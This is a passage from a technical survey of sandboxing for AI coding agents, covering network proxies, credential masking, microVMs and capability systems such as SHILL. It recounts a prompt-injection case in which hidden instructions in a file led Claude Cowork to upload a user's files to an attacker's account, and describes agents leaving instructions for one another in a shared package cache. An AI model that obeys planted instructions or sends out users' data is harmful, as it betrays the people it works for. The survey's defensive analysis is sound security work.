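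As an exception, Claude Code lets localhost and names ending in .localhost resolve to Ana's machine if she has allowed those names. Its proxy began checking addresses only recently, in version 2.1.284. Earlier versions connected to any address that an allowed name resolved to.

Codex's rule is stricter, but a company with an internal registry has to relax it by turning on `allow_local_binding`. On a Mac, that setting also opens port 53.

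OpenAI calls its check "best-effort" because the owner of a domain name can change the address it resolves to between the check and the connection. Apple rejected system-call interception because of the same kind of flaw. Connecting to the exact address that the proxy checked would fix the problem completely. Codex does not do this yet, so OpenAI advises users to add a firewall if they expect hostile name servers.

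Claude Code doesn't check addresses when it forwards traffic through a company's own proxy, because that proxy looks up the name.

### What a hostname doesn't say

The sandboxed command gives the proxy a hostname, then encrypts everything it sends. Because the proxy can't check whether the encrypted request matches that hostname, Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox might reach hosts outside the allowlist. Fixing this requires a proxy that decrypts the traffic.

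Such a proxy presents its own certificate in place of the website's, and the user has to make the command's tools trust it. The proxy can then read each request, re-encrypt it and send it on. Ana can supply one, but Claude Code then stops applying its host lists, prompts and address check to the traffic she sends there. Claude Code runs two proxies, one for web traffic and one for a more general protocol called SOCKS. A command can use either, so if Ana replaces only one, the command can still do whatever the less strict proxy allows.

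When the proxy decrypts traffic on a Mac, tools such as gh, GitHub's command-line program, may need a system service to verify the new certificate. Anthropic says the setting that lets sandboxed commands use this service also creates a possible way to send data out.

The larger problem is that allowing a hostname doesn't restrict what a command can do there. A public package registry accepts uploads as well as downloads, often at the same hostname, and anyone can open an account. If Ana allows the registry for downloads, a hostile package might use it to upload her source code to someone else's account. The proxy would permit the upload because the hostname is allowed.

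OpenAI acknowledges that its domain rules don't establish whether an allowed destination is trustworthy. Its guide *Shell*, about a tool that runs commands in hosted containers, advises allowing only domains that attackers can't use to receive stolen data. That is the right standard, but a public registry or code-hosting site would struggle to meet it.

### Data that left through a permitted address

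Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work. Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine and lets them reach only a list of approved hosts. The list must include Anthropic's API, because the product can't work without it.

A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. Every part of the sandbox worked as intended, and the proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its list.

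Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that decrypts traffic to this one service. It passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so a request with the attacker's key fails. It also blocks the headers used to make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

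Anthropic now thinks an allowed host is "better conceptualized as a capability grant", since allowing it exposes every function available there. The comparison is useful as a warning, but an allowed host is less restrictive than a capability, which would specify one object and the permitted operations, such as uploading to this user's account. The allowlist specified only a destination, so the attacker's key determined the account and the permitted operations. After the fix, a request has to show whose account it is for.

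The repair works because Anthropic knows which token each virtual machine should use. It would be harder to apply to every service a coding agent might contact.

### Rules about requests

A proxy that decrypts traffic can also check what a request does. OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy*, the guide to Codex's proxy, describes a "limited" mode that permits only the HTTP methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally read data without changing it. That restriction would block most uploads, though a GET request can still carry some data in its address.

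Limited mode would also break some downloads. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* lists rules that let an agent clone and fetch from GitHub but not push:

```text
program   /usr/bin/git
host      github.com, port 443
allow     GET   /**/info/refs*
          POST  /**/git-upload-pack
```

Git uses POST to fetch, so a rule based only on the HTTP method would block fetches. The request path distinguishes fetching from pushing, which uses git-receive-pack. NVIDIA's rule also applies only to the git program, so a test runner can't use it directly.

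This is a much narrower grant than "github.com", but writing the rule requires knowing how Git uses the web, and its two asterisks still match every repository on the site. Rules like these make sense for a few services that most developers use, but are probably too much work for the rest.

### Masking a GitHub token

Suppose Ana wants the test job to read an issue from GitHub with gh. The program needs a token, a secret string that GitHub accepts in place of her password. If the agent puts the token in the command's environment, a hostile package can copy it and use it from anywhere until Ana cancels it.

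Credential masking gives the command a placeholder instead. These settings would mask the token in Claude Code:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "network": {
      "tlsTerminate": {},
      "allowedDomains": ["registry.example", "api.github.com"]
    },
    "credentials": {
      "envVars": [
        {
          "name": "GH_TOKEN",
          "mode": "mask",
          "injectHosts": ["api.github.com"]
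        }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

When gh requests the issue, this happens:

1. Claude Code generates a placeholder for the session and puts it in GH_TOKEN for sandboxed commands.
2. gh reads the variable and sends a request to api.github.com with the placeholder where the token belongs.
3. The proxy decrypts the request and finds the placeholder.
4. The host is on the `injectHosts` list, so the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token.
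5. The proxy encrypts the request again and sends it to GitHub, which returns the issue.

A hostile package that reads GH_TOKEN gets only the placeholder. If the package sends the placeholder to registry.example, the proxy leaves it unchanged because that host isn't on the `injectHosts` list. Nobody can use the placeholder from another machine, because only Ana's proxy can replace it with the real token.

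Several details can undo this protection or stop it from working:

- If Ana leaves out `injectHosts`, the proxy inserts the real token in requests to every allowed host, including the registry.
- If she leaves out `tlsTerminate`, which is still experimental, the proxy can't see the placeholder. GitHub receives it unchanged and refuses the request, so the failure exposes nothing.
- Claude Code can also mask part of a credential file by searching for a pattern. By default, if the pattern matches nothing, commands can read the real file.
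- On a Mac, Claude Code hides a masked file completely, so tools that log in with it fail.

Claude Code ignores masking rules in a project's own files. Such a rule authorizes the proxy to send a real secret to a particular destination, so a downloaded repository could otherwise choose where the secret goes.

Masking works only for secrets that a program sends unchanged. Requests to Amazon's cloud service need a signature that the program calculates from the secret, and a signature calculated from a placeholder is invalid. Claude Code's proxy can detect most of these requests and sign them again with the real key, but some kinds, such as streaming uploads, still fail.

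Ana's SSH key has the same problem. Anthropic says that on Linux, Git can use SSH inside the sandbox if the host is allowed and the command can read the key file. A command that can read the key can also copy it. An SSH agent would avoid this by keeping the key and signing on request, but commands reach it through a UNIX socket, and Claude Code's Linux filter can't identify which socket a command is connecting to. Ana can only allow all UNIX sockets or none, and allowing all of them could expose Docker's. A masked token for GitHub is safer than exposing the key file or allowing all sockets.

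### Hosted versions

Both vendors offer masking for agents that run on the vendors' own servers. In OpenAI's version, a separate program applies the real secret only for approved destinations, and OpenAI says the secret never appears in text the model can see. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains Anthropic's version in more detail, including the option to replace placeholders in a request's headers, body or both.

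Replacing placeholders only in headers is safer, because an agent often builds the request body from text it is working on. If a placeholder got into the text of a public comment, for example, replacing it in the body could publish the secret. The default enables replacement in both, so users should limit it to headers.

The proxy also replaces credentials only in outgoing requests. If a program exchanges the stored secret for a temporary token, the new token reaches the sandbox unmasked in the reply. Anthropic advises making the exchange outside the sandbox and storing the resulting token.

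OpenAI's cloud version of Codex can avoid the problem by making secrets available while it installs the project's dependencies and removing them before the agent starts. This keeps the agent from misusing the secrets, but it doesn't help if the task itself involves GitHub.

### How far a placeholder resembles a capability

A placeholder works somewhat like a file descriptor, except that it refers to a record in the proxy rather than in the kernel. Either one lets a program use a resource without holding the underlying credential or kernel object.

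The owner can also withdraw access, as with the forwarding intermediary that Miller and colleagues proposed for capabilities. In Anthropic's hosted version, replacing or deleting a secret takes effect even in running sessions. Capsicum does not offer this for descriptors.

Ana's placeholder grants more than a descriptor for one file does, because it works for every request to api.github.com that her token permits. Suppose she keeps a copy of payroll on GitHub and her token covers all her repositories. A hostile package can't read the payroll folder in a well-configured sandbox, but it can request the copy by name and attach the placeholder. The proxy will supply the real token because it can't distinguish this request from the one for the issue. Masking keeps the package from stealing the token, but the package can still misuse it during the session.

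Ana can reduce the damage by creating a GitHub token that allows only read access, and only to app. This is probably the most useful step she can take, and it needs no support from the sandbox. But the token usually lasts for weeks and serves many tasks, so people tend to give it more permissions than any one task needs.

Codex's proxy can narrow the grant further. OpenAI describes rules that check a request's host, method, path and headers before the proxy inserts a GitHub token. In OpenAI's example, the proxy inserts the token only in POST and PUT requests under /repos/openai/. If a host has such rules, the proxy blocks any request to that host that doesn't match one of them. A rule allowing GET requests under /repos/ana/app/ would let the tests read Ana's issue but stop them from requesting payroll.

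The Codex rule also removes any token the command has put in the request, so a package can't use a key it brought for someone else's account in that request. Anthropic had to fix a flaw in Cowork that allowed such keys to be used. Claude Code's masking has no equivalent protection, because decrypting the traffic adds no checks on its content.

These rules still work by matching text, and they can't yet examine the body of a request. GitHub has a second interface in which every request goes to the same path and the body contains the operation, so a path rule must allow all of that interface or none of it.

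In one respect, Codex's design is less like a capability than Claude Code's. The command holds neither the token nor a placeholder for it, so any process in the sandbox can use the token's authority by sending a request of the right form. Docker's *Credentials* describes a similar design, in which the variable holds the text "proxy-managed" and the proxy writes the credential into requests to matching domains. With Claude Code, a process must also have the placeholder. A test runner could remove the placeholder from the environment before starting a package's code, although processes in the same sandbox can often read each other's variables.

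A real capability for the issue would be an object that can only be used to read that issue. Some runtimes give a program objects of this kind for services, instead of the services' addresses.

### Host lists that end with the command

Claude Code's auto mode has a better way to limit how long a grant lasts. Claude submits each command with a list of the hosts that command needs, and the proxy opens them only for that command and only until it ends.

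A classifier, not the user, normally approves the list. It reviews the hosts together with the command, even if a permission rule would otherwise have approved the command automatically. If Ana has written a rule that forces a prompt, she sees the hosts beside the command and approves both at once. The list can't override her denial of a host. Setting `strictAllowlist` turns the feature off.

If a command tries to reach a host that isn't on its list, the proxy refuses the connection without prompting the user. Claude sees the host's name in the result and can run the command again with that host added. This helps when Claude has forgotten a download server, but it also lets a hostile package show Claude any host name just by trying to connect to that host. The classifier then has to recognize that the tests have no reason to contact it. Anthropic reports that auto mode's classifier blocks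 only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it misses some risky ones.

Every process the command starts shares the list, so a hostile package has the same hosts as the package client that fetched it. Ana's agent can avoid this by splitting the job in two:

| Command | Hosts on its list |
|---|---|
| Download the packages | registry.example |
| Run the tests | None |

The tests now cannot send anything out unless Ana has already allowed hosts for the whole session. Some package managers run a package's code while installing it, so the first command is safe only if the agent turns that off.

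Codex's proxy has a hook that can instead allow connections to hosts that aren't on the list. In OpenAI's example, a user has approved all curl commands for a session, and the proxy then lets them connect to such hosts, although "deny" rules still apply. This saves a second prompt, but the user approved a kind of command and may not have considered where it would connect.

### The test job's network access

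With the sandbox on, commands in Claude Code and Codex cannot reach an outside host until someone allows it, except in Claude Code's bypassPermissions mode. Cursor allows the hosts on its built-in list by default.

A hostile package can't reach an unlisted host even if it knows the host's name, but any process in the sandbox can reach a listed host by name. Similarly, the package can reach any repository that Ana's token covers if it knows the repository's name.

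The smallest network grant is normally access to one port on one host. If the proxy decrypts traffic, the grant can be limited to one HTTP method and path. A grant can last for a single command in auto mode, for a session after a permission prompt, or until Ana edits her settings.

The proxy blocks new hosts unless they match a wildcard such as *.github.com. New functions at an allowed host are available immediately because the proxy's list doesn't restrict functions. A GitHub token for all of Ana's repositories also covers any new repository as soon as she creates it.

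The proxy makes network requests on behalf of every command, so a fault in it affects all of them. Anthropic says the kernel filters and virtual machines in its products have been dependable, while the proxy it wrote itself failed. The allowed hosts also act on the command's behalf. If a request includes Ana's token, GitHub performs it as Ana, which may start a build on a machine where none of her sandbox rules apply.

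## Containers and virtual machines around the whole agent

The sandboxes described so far mostly confine single commands. The agent itself runs under Ana's account, holds her login to the model service, and can propose retrying a failed command without the sandbox. Ana can instead put the agent, its tools and the project in a container or a virtual machine and let the agent work there without permission prompts. Compilers and shells run unmodified because the container or virtual machine has its own system folders.

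### Whose kernel answers

A container is a group of processes with its own namespaces and its own file tree, built from a stored image. Its processes still send system calls to the host's kernel, which also runs Ana's other programs. Docker argues that sharing the kernel was acceptable when developers knew what they had put in the container, but that with coding agents they no longer know.

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel in between. This kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program that handles most of the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host.

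A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel. The processor keeps the guest's memory separate from the host's, and a host program called the monitor emulates a disk and a network card. A microVM is a small virtual machine with few emulated devices, so its monitor needs less code.

| Boundary | What answers a command's system calls | Where a bug could let the command out |
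|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | Any part of that kernel the command can reach, or the program that sets up the container |
| gVisor | The Sentry | The Sentry, and then usually the part of the host's kernel that the Sentry uses |
| MicroVM | The guest kernel | The monitor, or the host's code for running virtual machines |

The difference matters because the Linux kernel is large. It had about 3,500 published flaws in the two years to May 2026, while the five engines in the next table had 11 in total. A container can't reach all of the kernel's code, but a flaw it can reach threatens the host directly. In a microVM, the same flaw normally gives a hostile package control of only the guest.

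### Five products on one server

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, tested five products for running AI-written code, each with its default settings:

| Product | Engine | Kinds of system call reaching the host in a Python data job | Details of the host exposed, out of 28 | Published engine flaws in two years (possible escapes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor, microVM | 8 | 1 | 2 (1) |
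| E2B | Firecracker, microVM | 13 | 0 | 2 (2) |
| Microsandbox | libkrun, microVM | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| gVisor | gVisor | 41 | 2 | 3 (0) |
| Daytona | runc, container | 62 | 10 | 4 (4) |

The first two measures rank the three kinds of boundary as their designs would suggest, but the flaw counts are too small to support a ranking. Libkrun's count of zero may only mean that nobody has looked for flaws, since the project has no public record of fuzzing, which finds bugs by feeding a program large amounts of malformed input. Of these five engines, only gVisor has continuous public fuzzing. The three possible escapes from microVMs all became public in 2026. By May, nobody had published a complete host takeover through any of them, but they are a reason not to treat a virtual machine as unbreakable.

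A product can also weaken the isolation its engine provides. Daytona starts its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which turns off the system-call filter and the AppArmor profile that Docker would otherwise apply. Arrakis lets programs in the guest use the device for running further virtual machines, which exposes kernel code that a build doesn't need. Removing the device from the guest would fix that.

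### Fixes that products don't pick up

A fix to an engine doesn't protect people whose product still contains the old version. Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured how long developers took to release fixes and how long products took to adopt them. For runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, the median time from announcing a flaw to releasing the fix was 0 days, mostly because the developers waited to announce the flaw until the fix was ready. In four recent cases, gVisor's developers released the fix 165 to 458 days before the flaw became public.

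The products vary much more:

| Product | Engine version in late May 2026 | Known flaws still open |
|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | Unchanged for 471 days, 12 releases behind | One for at least 90 days, another for at least 7 |
| E2B, self-hosted | Unchanged for 399 days | One for at least 44 days |
| E2B, hosted | Not public | Unknown |
| Microsandbox | Updated every one to three months | None published |
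| gVisor | Follows the latest release | None |
| Daytona | Current, through Docker | None |

The figures of 471 and 399 days measure how long each product had kept the same engine version. For most of that time, the version had no published flaw that a newer one fixed, so the last column is a better measure of the danger. The flaws behind Arrakis's 7-day delay and E2B's 44-day delay could each allow an escape, and both delays were still growing when the study ended.

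Daytona has the weakest kind of boundary of the five, but when installed according to its instructions, it had every published fix for its engine. Someone who instead installs runc from Ubuntu's archive gets a version with three escape flaws that Ubuntu has declined to fix there. Before choosing a microVM over a container, Ana should find out how the product updates its engine, though E2B's hosted customers have no public way to check.

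### What is behind the wall

The strength of a container or virtual machine's isolation is separate from how much the user exposes inside it. If Ana mounts her whole home folder in a microVM, a hostile package can read her SSH key without escaping the microVM. If she mounts only the app folder in an ordinary container, the package needs a flaw in the kernel or the container software to get the key. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) makes the same point about agents with too many permissions, which still have all their keys when they run inside a container or a microVM.

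A development container holds a project's tools, and an editor such as VS Code can open the project inside it. The container protects Ana's other files, but not the login she has put inside. OpenAI publishes an example for Codex with a firewall that allows only listed hosts. It also includes bubblewrap, so Codex can still confine individual commands if the container permits this. OpenAI warns that if the user turns off this inner sandbox, a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. It therefore recommends running Codex this way only with trusted repositories.

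OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns developers who host agents themselves that code written by the agent can read the key that connects its environment to OpenAI. OpenAI limits the damage by making the key work only for that connection, and advises keeping other credentials outside the environment.

Agents in separate sandboxes can also affect each other through a shared resource. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on agents that were isolated from each other but left instructions for one another in a shared package cache. The instructions changed what the other agents did. Stronger isolation around each sandbox wouldn't have prevented this, because each one had legitimate access to the cache. Separate caches, or a shared one that agents can only read, would close that route.

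### Codex cloud's two phases

Codex cloud runs tasks in containers on OpenAI's servers, so Ana's SSH key, startup file and payroll are not there unless she supplies them. OpenAI also changes what the container holds during a task:

1. In the setup phase, the container has network access and any secrets Ana has configured. It installs the project's dependencies.
2. OpenAI removes the secrets.
3. In the agent phase, the model works on the project. The container is offline unless Ana has turned on internet access.

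A program adapted to Capsicum follows a similar order: it uses its wide access first and gives it up before handling untrusted data. For the test job, the packages are downloaded during setup and the tests run offline. A hostile package that acts only when the tests load it can read the source code but cannot send it anywhere.

Setup is the weak point because any script that a package runs during installation would have access to both the network and the secrets. Removing a secret afterwards doesn't remove a copy that a script has saved elsewhere. Ana can reduce this risk by turning off installation scripts and giving setup only a token that can read from her registry.

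### Anthropic's three choices

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of three products, mainly because their users and locations differ.

Claude.ai, the chat service, runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers and discards the files after the session. No code runs on the user's computer, so the container protects Anthropic's systems and isolates customers from one another. Anthropic spent most of its review effort on the software around gVisor, which was newer than gVisor and had been tested far less against capable attackers. The drawback of this setup is that Claude can't work in the user's folders.

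Claude Code has to work there, so it uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap, which start quickly. Most of its users are developers who can read a shell command, so Anthropic accepts that they must sometimes approve one. This is the weakest part of the reasoning, because users often approve prompts without much attention.

Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic doesn't expect them to judge whether a command that finds and deletes files is safe. It therefore chose a boundary that doesn't depend on their judgment, a full virtual machine that uses Apple's or Microsoft's virtualization software. The machine contains only two folders from the host, the one the user selected and the .claude folder. The user's credentials stay in the host's password store, and the machine gets a token that has fewer permissions and that Anthropic can revoke separately.

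At first, Cowork's agent program ran inside the virtual machine along with the commands. No process outside could rerun a command without the sandbox, so Cowork avoided Claude Code's retry problem. But if the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the agent program out and left the commands inside, so that Claude could still help when the machine failed to start. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal. That is reasonable for the commands, which the machine still confines, but the agent program now depends on its own code to stay within bounds.

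Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some need to reach databases and other programs on the host. They now run like any other software the user has installed, so Claude can act through them with access that code inside the virtual machine doesn't have.

Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without deletion. The last option would stop accidental deletions like those by GPT-5.6, though the agent may still be able to overwrite a file's contents.

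The virtual machine also makes it harder for companies to monitor Cowork. Their security software tracks programs on the host, where Cowork appears only as one opaque process. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

### The test job in a microVM

Docker Sandboxes runs an agent in a microVM on the developer's machine, and Docker has also offered a hosted version since September 2026, according to InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026). Each sandbox has its own kernel and a separate network, so Docker expects that a problem in one guest kernel won't affect the host or other sandboxes. In *Docker Sandboxes Kits*, Bisi (2026) ran Command Code, an agent that Docker doesn't support, and used Docker's credential proxy to keep the agent's API key out of the microVM.

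Suppose Ana starts her agent this way, shares only app and allows the registry. The SSH key, the startup file and payroll don't exist in the guest. A hostile package that finds the path to payroll in a log file can't use it.

Inside the microVM, however, the agent, the package installer and the test runner have the same permissions. The package can change the agent's files or the installer's cache unless something else separates them. It can't copy the login that the proxy holds, but if the proxy recognizes requests only by their destination, the package can send its own requests to the model service on Ana's account. In a development container that stores the login, the package could copy it.

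Before Ana shares anything, the command has the guest's own tools and a fixed amount of memory. Capsicum and Landlock don't limit memory. The command can't use names from outside the guest, but any process running under the same account can generally use the names inside it. Ana can share as little as one folder, but everything in the microVM can use that folder for as long as she shares it, often across many tasks. If she adds a secret to app, it will appear in the guest immediately, but a new repository she creates elsewhere won't.

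The proxy and the monitor are among the programs that act for the command. Ana's editor and Git also still trust the files in app, as they did before she used a virtual machine. The virtual machine's file access is close to bubblewrap's minimal view, and its main advantage is the separate kernel.

### Dividing the inside

A second set of rules inside the wall can separate the agent from the tests. The four products in Amiet (2026), in *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents*, a comparison from Kudelski Security, differ in whether they provide a stronger wall, finer rules, or both:

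| Product | Separate kernel | Rules for what is inside |
|---|---|---|
| nono | No, it uses Landlock or Seatbelt | Each tool call can have its own permissions |
| Docker Sandboxes | Yes, a microVM | A network policy and a credential proxy |
| Microsandbox | Yes, a microVM | The guest's ordinary ones |
| OpenShell | No, it adds to a container | Landlock, seccomp and network rules for each program |

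NVIDIA's *Which self-hosted agent sandbox gives stronger security guarantees than cloud-based alternatives* (2026) names OpenShell, NVIDIA's own product, as the answer. This claim is too broad because Landlock runs in the same kernel as the container. A serious kernel flaw could defeat both, while a microVM would still have the virtual machine boundary. OpenShell's advantage is that it can give the package installer access to the registry while giving the test runner none.

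Nono goes further toward capability confinement by giving each tool call its own limited permissions and a placeholder for the real key. The test runner therefore doesn't have to receive the same access as the agent. But a hostile package still has the permissions of the tool call that loads it.

Another option is to leave the agent outside and send every command into a sandbox. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes tools that do this for Claude Code, Codex and Pi, including prototypes that use Apple's containers and the QEMU virtual machine. Commands can reach only the folders and hosts the user allows, and the agent's login can stay outside, so code run by the tests has less to steal. The package installer and the test runner still need separate sandboxes if they are to have different access.

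With any of these designs, users still need to keep secrets out of the project, because a sandbox that shares the whole project also shares its .env file. In September 2026, TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* tested Claude Code's sandbox, nono and two of the company's own tools against six kinds of attack, using a project with a .env file full of API keys. No tool blocked everything, though TNG considered each better than no sandbox.

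### Start-up time and memory

Start-up time is no longer a strong argument against virtual machines. Pillar Security's *Your AI agent will run untrusted code now what* quotes about 90 milliseconds for a Daytona container and 150 for an E2B microVM. Those figures are for particular products and don't predict how long Ana's laptop would take. An agent that keeps one machine open also waits for start-up only once per session.

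Memory may matter more on a laptop. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, the memory available to each guest, as opposed to the memory it used, was about 0.5 gigabytes in E2B and Microsandbox and about 19 in Arrakis. Docker says its sandboxes run at the same speed as the host, but the best way to test that claim would be with builds that read thousands of shared files.

Warski compares Docker's microVM with Sandcat, a tool built around development containers. Sandcat fits more easily into editors such as VS Code and IntelliJ, while Docker's product lets the agent start its own containers. Both need extra settings for Java, and some compiled programs need even more work. A developer who gives up on configuring them may go back to running the agent directly under their own account.

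## Ordinary programs under capabilities: SHILL, WASI and agents without a shell

Everything inside a container or virtual machine usually shares the same access. Capsicum can give each program its own access, but ordinary shells and compilers fail in capability mode. SHILL is the most complete of several attempts to run existing programs under capabilities. In 2014 it confined unmodified compilers with little slowdown in most tests. Its main drawback was the work needed to find out which files each program needs.

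### Scripts that receive their files

*SHILL* (Moore, Dimoulas and colleagues, 2014) presented a scripting language for FreeBSD. Like a shell script, a SHILL script mostly starts other programs, but it can't open a file by its path. Its caller has to pass it files and directories as capabilities, which are file descriptors wrapped in SHILL objects. A script can look up a file in a directory it holds, but it can't use ".." to reach the parent. It also can't leave a capability in a file or a shared variable for another script to use.

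The first capabilities have to come from the ordinary file system. A second kind of script, called an ambient script, opens files by path with the user's full access and passes them on as capabilities. It can do almost nothing else, and its commands run in order. The part of the job that runs with all of Ana's access is therefore a short list of commands that she can read.

Each function that a script offers to others has a contract, which lists the capabilities the function needs and what it may do with them. For the test job, simplified contracts might look like this:

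```text
provide fetch :
  {lockfile : is_file && readonly,
   packages : dir(+create_file with full_priv,
                  +create_dir with full_priv),
   net      : socket_factory,
   tools    : native_wallet} → void;

provide run_tests :
  {app      : is_dir && readonly,
   packages : is_dir && readonly,
   build    : dir(+create_file with full_priv,
                  +create_dir with full_priv),
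   log      : is_file && writeable,
   tools    : native_wallet} → void;
```

The first function, `fetch`, downloads the packages, and the second runs the tests. Only `fetch` receives the right to create network connections, and it never receives the source code, which the tests can read. The `tools` argument bundles the capabilities that compilers and other programs need to start.

The words that begin with a plus sign are privileges. SHILL has 24 for files and directories and seven for network sockets. The `with` part sets the rights to whatever an operation produces. The tests can create a file in `build` and do anything with it, but they get no new rights to files that are already there. Capsicum can't express this, because everything beneath a directory inherits the same rights. But a build that updates files left by an earlier run would need a wider contract.

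SHILL enforces a contract by wrapping each capability in a proxy object that checks every operation. If a script breaks its contract, SHILL stops it and reports which part was at fault. Contracts also give an auditor a policy to read, and the lack of one is a complaint about Capsicum. Ana can read the contract's few lines instead of the whole script, but she does have to read them, because a hostile script could come with a contract that requires too much access.

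### Confining an unmodified compiler

The language can't control a compiler written in C, so SHILL runs every such program in a sandbox. A kernel module enforces it through the TrustedBSD MAC Framework, which is also the basis of Seatbelt:

1. SHILL creates a process and a session, a group of processes that share the same rights.
2. The module labels each file and directory that the script passed in with the session's rights to it.
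3. The process gives up all other access to the resources that SHILL controls, and the compiler starts.
4. When the compiler opens a file by path, the kernel looks up one part of the path at a time. After each successful lookup, the module copies the appropriate rights from the directory to whatever the kernel found in it.
5. If the session lacks a right, the operation fails and the compiler gets an ordinary error.

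Many programs use `..`, so banning it would break them. The module allows the lookup but doesn't pass on any rights. A test in `app/tests` can open `../main.c` because the session already has rights to `app`. It can't go up one more level and down into `payroll`, because the session has no rights to `/home/ana`.

The compiler still names files by path, so it can be a confused deputy within its sandbox, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge. In this respect, the sandbox resembles Landlock more than Capsicum. But a SHILL script can't give a program access that the script's own caller withheld, whereas an agent that writes a Landlock rule set can usually draw on all of Ana's access.

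The framework also limits how precise the sandbox can be. It can't distinguish adding to a file from overwriting it, so a program that needs one of these rights gets both. It doesn't check reads and writes on devices such as terminals, so a sandboxed program can ignore SHILL's limits on a terminal it has received.

### Finding out what a program needs

Even `cat`, which prints a file, needs eight capabilities for libraries and configuration files, in addition to the program itself, its input and its output. Listing these by hand for each command would be tedious, so SHILL collects them in a wallet, a table that maps names to groups of capabilities. SHILL's standard library searches the usual folders for a program, runs `ldd` to list the libraries the program loads, and adds any files those libraries are known to need.

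Automatic collection still missed some folders that programs needed. The OCaml compiler failed because the wallet lacked a folder of OCaml's libraries. After the team added that folder, another OCaml tool failed because it couldn't write to /tmp. The team then gave the tool access to /tmp under a contract that let each run change only the files it had created.

SHILL can log every refused operation, and it has a debugging mode that grants missing rights automatically and records them. Developers can thus find the rights a program needs by trial and error, much as they do when writing Seatbelt profiles. SHILL's advantage is that once someone has worked out what OCaml needs, any script can reuse the answer. An agent's vendor could similarly publish tested wallets for common compilers. OpenAI and Cursor already maintain lists of system paths, which are a rough version of this.

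### The case studies

The team wrote SHILL scripts for four tasks, two of them in both a simple and a stricter version:

| Task | Lines in ambient script | Lines in other scripts | Contract lines among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading homework, one sandbox | 22 | 22 | 14 |
| Grading homework, rewritten in SHILL | 16 | 78 | 6 |
| Downloading, building and installing Emacs | 114 | 91 | 45 |
| Running the Apache web server | 27 | 30 | 20 |
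| Searching source files, one sandbox | 11 | 27 | 5 |
| Searching source files, one sandbox per match | 9 | 60 | 11 |

Grading is much like the test job, because it compiles code from people the grader doesn't trust and runs it against a test suite. The team started with an ordinary 61-line shell script. In the simple version, they ran it unchanged in a sandbox that let it read the submissions and tests and write only to the working and output folders. This protected the rest of the server, but one student's program could still read another's homework.

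The rewritten grading script runs each submission in its own sandboxes, with no access to other students' work or grades. A coding agent could use the same structure to keep one package's tests from accessing another's files, which would require rewriting the test script but not the compiler.

The script for the Emacs text editor divides a package installer into functions with different permissions. Only the download function can use the network. The install function can add files to the installation folder but can't read, change or remove what is already there. The uninstall function can remove only the files on a list.

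SHILL's network rights distinguish kinds of connection, not websites. Ana would still need a sandbox proxy to limit `fetch` to the registry.

The case studies show that SHILL's own designers could use the language, but not how often other people would write contracts that are too permissive. Lecture notes in UC San Diego's *Building Secure Systems using Programming Languages and Analysis* judge SHILL scripts "definitely" safer than shell scripts but raise the same doubt, noting that the ambient scripts "are not tiny" and asking for a more methodical evaluation of SHILL's security.

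### The slowdowns

Moore and colleagues ran each task 50 times on a six-core server, with and without SHILL:

| Task | Time compared with no sandbox | Main cause of any slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Emacs script in SHILL | No significant difference | None |
| Grading, rewritten in SHILL | 1.13 times | Checking contracts and creating 5,371 sandboxes |
| Most tasks in a single sandbox | At most 1.21 times | Various |
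| Downloading Emacs | 1.73 times | Starting SHILL |
| Searching, one sandbox per match | 6.01 times | Creating and using 15,292 sandboxes |
| Uninstalling Emacs | 6.61 times | Starting SHILL |

SHILL's worst figure, for uninstalling Emacs, is the least important because 0.65 of the 0.82 seconds went on starting Racket, the language SHILL is written in. A version of SHILL that stayed running between commands would avoid most of that delay.

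The search's slowdown is more worrying for coding agents. The search took about a minute instead of ten seconds because SHILL created a new sandbox for each of more than 15,000 short `grep` commands. Setting up each sandbox took just over a millisecond, and checking contracts and running so many brief sandboxes added more time. A build that started thousands of small compiler processes in separate sandboxes could slow down in the same way. Using one sandbox for each stage of the test job would add very little time.

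SHILL therefore runs existing programs with little slowdown, but its scripts take more effort to write. Installation is the larger obstacle for an agent's vendor. The prototype was a kernel module for FreeBSD 9.2, and most developers use macOS or Linux. Moore and colleagues say those systems have similar mechanisms, but only an administrator can load a kernel module, and Apple controls what can be loaded into the macOS kernel.

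### Plash and the command line

Plash, an older shell for Linux, needs no kernel module because it changes the C library that most programs use to open files. According to Savannah's *Plash*, the changed open() sends a message to a file server outside the sandbox, which returns a file descriptor if it allows the request. Each program runs under an unprivileged account in an almost empty root directory, so it can't bypass the server by making the usual system calls directly.

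Plash also has an elegant way to decide what to grant. ROX's *New toy* gives examples like these:

```text
cat text              read the file named text
rm text               fails, because rm may only read it
rm => text            succeeds, because the arrow grants writing
make 'all' + => .     write anywhere in the current folder
```

The user has to name the file anyway, so naming it also grants access. The last line is an exception for programs like `make`, which open files that nobody has named. Ana would have to use that form for the test job, which would make all of `app` writable, including `.git` and the editor's settings.

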